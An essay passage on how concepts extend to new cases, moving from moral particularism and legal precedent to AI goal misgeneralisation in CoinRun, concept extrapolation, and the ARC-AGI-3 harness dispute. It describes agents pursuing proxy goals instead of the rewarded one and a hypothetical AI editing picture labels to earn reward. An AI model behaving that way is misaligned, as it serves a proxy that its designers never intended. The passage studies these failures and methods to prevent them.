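The psychologist Eleanor Rosch similarly assumed that attributes in the world people perceive are correlated rather than randomly mixed. Animals with feathers usually have wings, for example. Categories that follow such correlations give people a lot of information for little effort.

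McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects but don't form a group in physics. They can have levers, wheels or motors, but they share a use. Whether a category has an essential feature therefore depends on which features a description may mention. "Made for opening tins" is close to a definition, but a network that receives only pixels would have to infer the use from the shape, and could easily get an unfamiliar design wrong.

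### The argument that there must be a pattern

Moral philosophers have argued most directly about whether people can apply a concept to new cases if its instances follow no pattern. Moral particularists deny that morality consists of principles. Some also hold the shapelessness thesis, which says that right acts have no feature in common apart from being right, at least none that we can describe in non-moral terms.

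Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked it in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who hears that a person broke a promise and judges the act wrong. On learning that it saved a life, the judge calls it right, and on learning that many more people died as a result, calls it wrong again. Each change of verdict follows a change in the description. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their main argument, which applies to any concept:

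1. People learn a concept from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which the learners have picked up.
4. So the cases follow a pattern, although it may be enormously complex.

The common feature need not be essential in the usual sense. If some games have the feature F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, then all games have "F₁ or F₂ or F₃", just as all the strings contain M or Q. Tsu distinguishes this from a trivial condition such as "is chess, or is tennis, or is poker", which we could write for any collection of things. Unlike a list of known games, a condition on features can also apply to games invented later.

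Jackson and colleagues also argue that words apply because of how things are. If two acts are alike in every non-moral respect, it makes no sense to call one right and the other wrong. They find it incredible that people could use "right" so consistently if right acts had nothing non-moral in common. Most particularists accept the claim about identical acts. But *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) explains that both sides agree this claim does not produce a moral principle. It guarantees only an endless table that pairs every possible situation with a verdict. Such a table would be full of irrelevant details, would not explain the verdicts, and could not be learned from a few examples.

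The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. A remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason not to. This is a serious objection to any method that gives each feature a fixed weight, but a feature whose effect varies in this way can still follow a simple rule. For example, if a case belongs to a category when it has exactly one of two features, x and y, then having x counts in favour of membership when y is absent and against it when y is present.

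Dancy also challenges the third premise. He cites Rosch's work to argue that people learn the features of typical members, which other members may lack. This explains why people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one, a difference that a feature shared equally by all birds would not explain. Similarly, John Horty, in his work on default reasoning, describes people as learning generalisations with exceptions. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they withdraw the inference when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

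These accounts are plausible and remove the need for essential features, but they still require a pattern in the broad sense that Jackson and colleagues allow. If people accept an animal as a bird whenever it is similar enough to a prototype, then all the animals they accept share the property of being similar enough to that prototype. The exemplar model, which uses total similarity to remembered cases, also gives a shared property of this kind, although one that would take very long to state.

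A pattern can be too complex to state and still be learnable. The ResNet18 that detects metastases has about 11 million weights, which nobody can turn into a short list of features, yet the network learned them from a finite number of examples and does well on new ones. Neural networks like this have weakened Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has produced a convincing one for "game".

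This helps Jackson and colleagues less than it might seem, because a network gives a definite answer for every input even if the category has no pattern. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that standard image networks could learn a training set perfectly with randomly assigned labels. Such a network will classify any new photograph, but its answers can't be better than chance because the labels follow no pattern. The argument therefore depends on the word "correctly" in the second premise, since a judge can give confident and consistent answers without having learned anything about the cases.

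Another reply, which Tsu draws from the philosopher John McDowell, is that the pattern may lie in people's responses rather than in the things they respond to. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see filial piety, while a foreigner may have no idea why the term applies, even after watching the performance several times. On this view, learning a concept means learning to see things as a community does. A model could do that too, but it would have to learn from the community, because studying the dancing alone would not be enough.

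A limited version of the argument survives these replies. If a judge is reliably right about a wide range of new cases, something must connect those cases with the old ones, such as a cause, a common use or a community's way of seeing things. The argument doesn't establish that this connection can be described briefly, or at all, or that it extends beyond the cases tested. Particularists can therefore still claim that good judgement needs neither a list nor features with fixed importance. The encyclopedia describes a similar position, in which moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances.

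The word "jade" shows why the last limit matters. People apply it to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and Tsu uses this example to argue that people can use a word consistently for things that don't share a common nature. The two minerals are similar enough for carving, but a chemist who has analysed only jadeite can't assume that the next piece of jade has the same composition.

### How far people agree, and how well models match them

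Without a list to check answers against, researchers can still measure whether judges agree. The largest set of human judgements uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Martin Hebart and colleagues (2020) showed people three objects at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and collected about 1.46 million choices from more than 5,000 people. Participants weren't told which respects matter, so they had to infer them from the three objects. With a cat, a tiger and a sofa, most people would probably pick the sofa, but someone who thinks of living rooms might pick the tiger.

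To measure agreement, Hebart and colleagues showed some of the same triplets to many people. Somebody who always guessed the most popular choice would be right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Agreement between individuals is lower than that. If 67 per cent of people chose one object in every triplet and the others split evenly, two people picked at random would agree with probability

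$$0.67^2+0.165^2+0.165^2\approx 0.50.$$

Hebart and colleagues nevertheless fitted a model that came close to this limit, predicting about 65 per cent of new choices correctly. It describes each object by 49 numbers, many of which correspond to recognisable properties, such as being made of metal or being related to food. The model learned these numbers from people's choices, so no one had to supply a list of relevant features.

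Networks trained for other purposes match people less well. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision networks with the same human choices. A network's size and architecture made almost no difference to the match, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The researchers then used some of the human choices to rescale and recombine the numbers in a network's representation. This improved the match considerably, even on other collections of similarity judgements. Much of the information needed to match people's judgements was already in the networks, but they weighted it differently from people.

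Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) then tried to change the networks themselves. They adjusted one large vision model until it imitated people's choices on THINGS, and used it to generate odd-one-out answers for a much larger collection of photographs. They fine-tuned other vision models on these answers. These models matched people's judgements better on several similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements ranging from broad distinctions between categories to fine ones within a category. Their outputs were also more often uncertain where people were unsure, and they scored higher on tests of classification from few examples and robustness to changes in the inputs.

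The improvement on those other tests is encouraging, since the models had learned more than how to copy answers to one kind of question. But most of these tests use photographs and categories that people chose and labelled, so people's judgements of similarity are likely to be a good guide there. The results are weaker evidence about tasks such as predicting toxicity, where molecules that look nearly identical to chemists can have very different effects.

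Agreement between judges puts an upper limit on their accuracy but guarantees very little. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and give the same answer to a share A of them. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, both may be right or both wrong. Their average accuracy can therefore be anything from

$$\frac{1-A}{2}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{1+A}{2}.$$

If two people answer the same yes-or-no questions and agree on 90 per cent of them, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. Agreement is still the right measure for a question such as which of three objects looks most out of place, where there may be no correct answer beyond what people say. It is not enough for a question such as whether an animal that looks like a fish breathes air, because a thousand people could agree that a whale does not and all be wrong.

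### Precedent in law

Courts in England and the United States regularly have to judge similarity without a complete list of relevant features. When no statute settles a dispute, judges look for earlier decisions in similar cases and follow them unless they find a relevant difference. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, examine computer programs that model this practice. They point out that the more a designer knows about which features matter, the less the program needs earlier cases, because the designer could write a rule instead. When the designer knows little, earlier cases are most useful but also hardest to describe.

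HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley, compares disputes over trade secrets by a fixed set of factors, each of which strengthens or weakens one side's position. Suppose an engineer signed an agreement not to disclose a process, then copied the company's documents and joined a rival. The company, however, had already shown the process to outsiders. The program finds three precedents:

| Precedent | Factors it shares with the new case |
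|---|---|
| A | signed agreement, disclosure to outsiders |
| B | signed agreement |
| C | copied documents |

HYPO ranks one precedent above another if the first shares with the new case every factor that the second shares, and at least one more. If each shares a factor with the new case that the other does not, HYPO does not rank them. Lawyers for each side can then cite the precedent that suits them, and HYPO generates arguments and counter-arguments on this basis.

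We can rank A above B without choosing weights, because if we added up the weights of the shared factors, A would come first whatever positive weight we gave each one. Whether A comes above C depends on how much copying documents matters compared with the other two factors. HYPO avoids choosing weights by leaving such pairs unranked.

Ashley and Edwina Rissland defended this choice by arguing that fixing weights early could cut off useful lines of argument, and that a single number hides the reasons lawyers need to give. They added that a factor's importance changes with the other facts, and that lawyers don't reason with numerical weights and would distrust an opinion that did. Hahn and Chater reply that people may use weights without being aware of them, as they seem to in many psychological experiments. The fact that a factor's importance changes with context is an argument only against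 fixed weights. For example, a cheque is evidence that someone intends to honour a contract, but much weaker evidence if the chequebook was stolen.

Hahn and Chater mainly suggest separating the search for relevant precedents from the decision in the case. They think weights are hard to avoid in the search, because a lawyer has to treat some facts as more important than others to find anything useful. They agree that judges should keep the weights open when making the decision, since settling them amounts to deciding the case. This division is reasonable, but Hahn and Chater admit that their arguments for weights are not conclusive and that nobody knows how people arrive at the right weights.

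A program also needs to compare more than the wording of cases. A motorcycle accident may be a good precedent for a car accident, because both involve vehicles. But a case in which a car hits a wall is a poor match for one in which a bicycle hits a parked car, even though both involve a car. Karl Branting's program GREBE handles such differences better than HYPO, because it compares how the parties and objects in each case are related and can infer facts that the description leaves out.

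Neither HYPO nor GREBE can deal with a relevant fact of a new kind. A court once had to decide whether a murderer could inherit from his victim. The rules of inheritance made him the heir and contained no exception for murder, but the court ruled against him on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. HYPO can't represent a fact outside its fixed set of factors, and GREBE ignores facts in the new case that have no counterpart in the precedent. A third program, CHIRON, can point out such a fact but can't determine whether it matters.

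The philosopher Richard Holton proposes that moral principles contain a hidden condition that covers this problem. On his account, "Lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one. The condition specifies what a judge has to check, but not how to check it. Hahn and Chater likewise conclude that only general knowledge can show whether a new fact is important.

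Even when all the facts are familiar, judges have to decide how broadly to describe them. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained the remains of a snail. The case could be a precedent about snails in bottles, about foreign objects in food and drink, or about dangerous objects in goods of any kind. A dispute over a worm in a bottle matches the second description but not the first. The facts don't determine which description is right, and judges also consider what the law should achieve.

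Legal reasoning is an uncertain model for other judgements of similarity, because a court that rules two cases alike partly makes them alike in law, whereas a laboratory that rules two chemicals alike does not change their toxicity. Hahn and Chater recommend using case-based programs mainly to find precedents in areas of law with many fairly uniform cases. One such program retrieves past decisions on building regulations and leaves the final decision to the user.

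## Extending a concept when its usual features come apart

Some new cases separate features that always occurred together in the old ones. A husky in snow did this for the classifier that learned to detect snow. The number of feature combinations for which the training data don't settle the answer grows quickly with the number of features. If ten yes-or-no features always agree in training, the data give the right answer for only two of the 1,024 possible combinations.

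### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem use CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A program, called an agent, learns the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The agent's way of choosing actions is called its policy.

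In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for getting a coin, and trained them on many varied levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed randomly in test levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level.

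"Go to the wall" would have earned the same reward. To separate it from "go right", the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so finding what one component responds to may not reveal what the agent will do.

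Sometimes it isn't clear which behaviour would be a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and its training was consistent with both.

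More varied training helps, but developers have to know which features to vary, and the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

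### Searching for cases that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the informative levels automatically. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this policy, which will score 0 in every later maze where the cheese is not on its path.

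Their method replaces average reward with regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best policy on a level θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where V is the expected reward. A second program keeps choosing levels on which the agent's regret is high. For the policy that always goes to the corner, it chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where regret is 1, so the agent gets plenty of practice on them. If training brings the regret on the worst level down to ε, then the policy is within ε of the best on every level, and therefore on any mixture of them. This is why the guarantee survives a change in how common the levels are.

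In experiments on small grid mazes, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though some of their agents still went to the wrong place. The proof also assumes that developers can generate the levels that separate the goals and reward the agent correctly on them. Both are easy when the goal is to reach cheese in a maze. For a goal such as preventing harm, developers would have to assign the right reward in strange cases where people may not know what they want.

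### Concepts that outlive their definitions

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats these failures as one kind of a much older problem. In AXRP's episode 18, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it "model splintering" when the features used to define a goal or concept stop fitting the world. Concept extrapolation is the task of carrying the concept over to the new situation. He places all cases on one scale, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in basic physics.

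Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor. Energy in relativity differs slightly from energy in Newton's physics, but physicists agree on how the two are connected. Other concepts, such as temperature, have several legitimate successors. Temperature began as the difference between a day that feels hot and one that feels cold. One successor is a quantity in physics, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and another is the sensation, which psychologists and neuroscientists study.

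Armstrong's example for AI is a system rewarded for pictures of smiling people. These pictures all have the word "happy" written on them, and pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". If the system later becomes able to edit the text, it can put "happy" on a picture of a miserable face. At that point, Armstrong wants it to recognise that expression and text no longer always match, and to produce a separate candidate goal for each.

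Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, divides the task into three steps:

1. Notice that a case is new in a way that matters to the goal.
2. Choose the features by which to decide it.
3. Decide, then review the decision and improve it with outside feedback.

Unfamiliarity scores address only part of the first step. In CoinRun, a new background could change most of the picture without mattering, whereas moving the coin matters a great deal but changes only a few pixels. The second step is again the problem of relevant similarity, which Armstrong does not claim to have solved. He thinks people judge relevant similarity largely by instinct, and proposes to study how they do it.

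### May a value be dropped?

Armstrong argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Scientists gave up vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force, when they found no use for it. An AI system that predicts the world well could likewise stop using the concept of suffering. But if people have told it to avoid human suffering, it has to redefine the concept rather than discard it, because without it the instruction would rule nothing out. Observations can correct a factual concept, but they can't establish which extension of a value is right.

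People don't always have to redefine a concept when its usual features stop occurring together. A villager who wants to protect the neighbours from witches, and then learns that there are none, doesn't need a new definition of "witch". The aim was to keep the neighbours from harm, and witches mattered only because of a false belief. Armstrong's own slides for a talk on extending moral categories, *“Generalised” models*, list "Honour is vital" among the moral views of different periods. Many people have since dropped much of what honour once demanded, such as fighting duels. The argument that people have to redefine their concepts is therefore convincing only for things they value for their own sake, and deciding which those are is itself a judgement about values.

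Its practical conclusion still holds despite this objection. People may decide to give up a value, but a program should not make that decision for them just because it can now make its predictions without the concept.

Even when observation can't settle the matter, designers can sometimes say what they meant. The CoinRun designers, for example, wanted the agent to get the coin. But people don't always have an answer ready. The same slides describe a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. These loyalties could mostly coexist until Yugoslavia broke up. If asked in 1985 which mattered more, this person might have had to make up an answer on the spot, and a system that recorded it would have recorded a new choice rather than an existing preference.

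Armstrong's favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he acknowledges went far beyond what the authors wrote and intended. Most people now would agree that this extension was right, but they judge it with hindsight. If each stage had required the original authors' approval, it might never have happened. The third step therefore depends heavily on whose feedback counts, which Armstrong doesn't specify.

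### Training two classifiers to disagree

For simpler concepts, the second and third steps have a working method. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several output layers, called heads, that act as separate classifiers. All the heads must fit the labelled data but give different answers on a set of unlabelled cases. A person then provides the information needed to choose one head.

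Simply rewarding disagreement would not be enough. A head that gave the opposite of another head's answer on every unlabelled case would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. Lee and colleagues instead make the heads' answers statistically independent, by reducing their mutual information. This measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

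where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled cases for which the first head answers a and the second answers b. The full training loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{labels}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i).$$

The first term penalises errors on labelled cases, and the last keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled case. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

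Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones contain all four combinations in equal numbers.

| Unlabelled photograph | Head that uses the animal | Head that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |

Each pair of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so the answers are independent and their mutual information is 0. It would be log 2, or about 0.69, if both heads used the animal or if one head always gave the opposite answer to the other. Training therefore favours one head for each feature.

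To choose between the heads, the method ranks the unlabelled cases by how much they divide the heads, and a person labels those at the top. Here, one label for a cow on sand is enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at maps of which parts of a picture each head relies on.

The largest improvement came on photographs of water birds and land birds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture with a mismatched background, so that background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. The two-headed network reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 for two networks trained separately, which tend to learn the same easy feature. The method also did better with four labels from the new distribution than two alternatives did with 128.

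The method also worked on a more realistic change of source. On the CAMELYON slides, it used unlabelled patches from a hospital absent from the labelled data and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent. An earlier method reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 per cent when developers tuned it using group labels, but only 40.6 per cent when they tuned it using average accuracy.

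### When the right hypothesis is missing

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the success of such methods depends heavily on the mixture of unlabelled cases. If the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal head and the background head always give opposite answers. This makes their mutual information as high as possible, so the loss penalises exactly the pair of heads we want. D-BAT, a related method that rewards outright disagreement, works best on such a mixture and worse on an even one. In tests on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, both methods were up to 30 percentage points less accurate on other mixtures than on their best one. Neither method can work if the unlabelled cases never separate the features.

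Users don't know the mixture in advance, because finding it requires labels. They also need a collection of cases in which the usual features don't occur together, and they may not have one before the first strange case arrives.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of network and pretraining. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered it by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues constructed unlabelled data on which one type of network generalised and another did no better than guessing, then reversed the result with different data. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. This seriously limits the method, because a person can choose only among the hypotheses the heads have learned. If no head classifies images by the animal, labelling a cow on sand shows at best that the existing heads are wrong.

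Armstrong describes the same dependence using a picture of one handwritten 0 above another. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of possible hypotheses. Which ones are worth separating depends on which parts vary independently in the unlabelled pictures.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a method of this kind to the game of the same name. The agent first learned from ordinary levels, then collected pictures, without reward, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. The algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical picture for each and chose the reward for getting the coin, and the agent trained further on it. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000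 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so the fairest measure is the improvement over the first row. This was 16.2 points for ACE with a person's choice and 3.6 for ordinary training. ACE's gain is large for a single answer to a question with two options. But the subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result, because the agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. ACE is also proprietary, so others cannot easily check the result.

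### Do language models have this ability?

Armstrong claims that people have an ability he calls strong generalisation, which lets them act sensibly in new situations without losing track of their aims. He thinks current language models lack it and probably won't develop it, and he attributes their high benchmark scores to the vast amount of data they learned from. He grants that they are good at the third step, discussing what follows from a description, but says they accept the features they are given. When he described a plucked chicken to Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale, stupid fellow, the model concluded that the fellow was human. This is weak evidence, because a person given only that description might well conclude the same.

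ARC-AGI-3 is a much better test of part of his claim. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models of spring 2026 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

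The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Developers can also set how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
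|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Companies and journalists disagree about which harness to use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official setup understated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

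The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for comparing models, but 99.9 per cent seems at least as relevant to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were just thinking. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not.

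These results are strong evidence against the broad claim that language models can't cope with new situations, but they are much less informative about values. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and a player who guesses the goal wrongly fails to complete the level and can try something else. In CoinRun's test levels, by contrast, the agent received no signal that it was pursuing the wrong goal. A model could be excellent at discovering the goal of a game and still extend a human instruction in a way that nobody wanted. Skill in one area doesn't guarantee intended behaviour in another, as with the models described earlier that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code.

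### What would change each side's mind

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as saturating ARC-AGI-3, a description that treats the score with OpenAI's own context management as decisive. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and thinks a future AGI should also solve the games with the Standard harness. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. It is considering testing open-ended innovation next.

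Armstrong would accept a benchmark only if its designers controlled what information and methods a system could use. A classifier trained on enough huskies in snow would pass the wolf test, but he would say that the extra photographs had merely made the test cases familiar. The demand for such controls is reasonable, but a sceptic could use it to dismiss any success afterwards, since nobody outside the company that trained a large model knows everything in its training data. Armstrong has remarked that both sides can find strong confirmation in the same evidence. To avoid this, they would have to agree before the test which training data would disqualify a result.

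A fair test of Armstrong's claim about values could follow the design of CoinRun. Researchers would teach a language model a goal through examples in which two features always agree, then present cases in which they conflict, across many subjects and without further training. People would get the same information. The model would do well if its answers identified the ambiguity when it mattered, named the conflicting features and included a useful question. It would do badly if its answers followed one feature without expressing doubt, or included questions about every trivial difference. If models matched people on such cases at the first attempt, Armstrong would have to give up the claim that they lack the ability. He says that his research would then become more urgent, because developers would have less time to build the ability into a system's goals. If models kept failing while people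 succeeded, even with the models' memory and reasoning preserved between steps, high scores on new games would be a poor reason to trust them with new moral cases.
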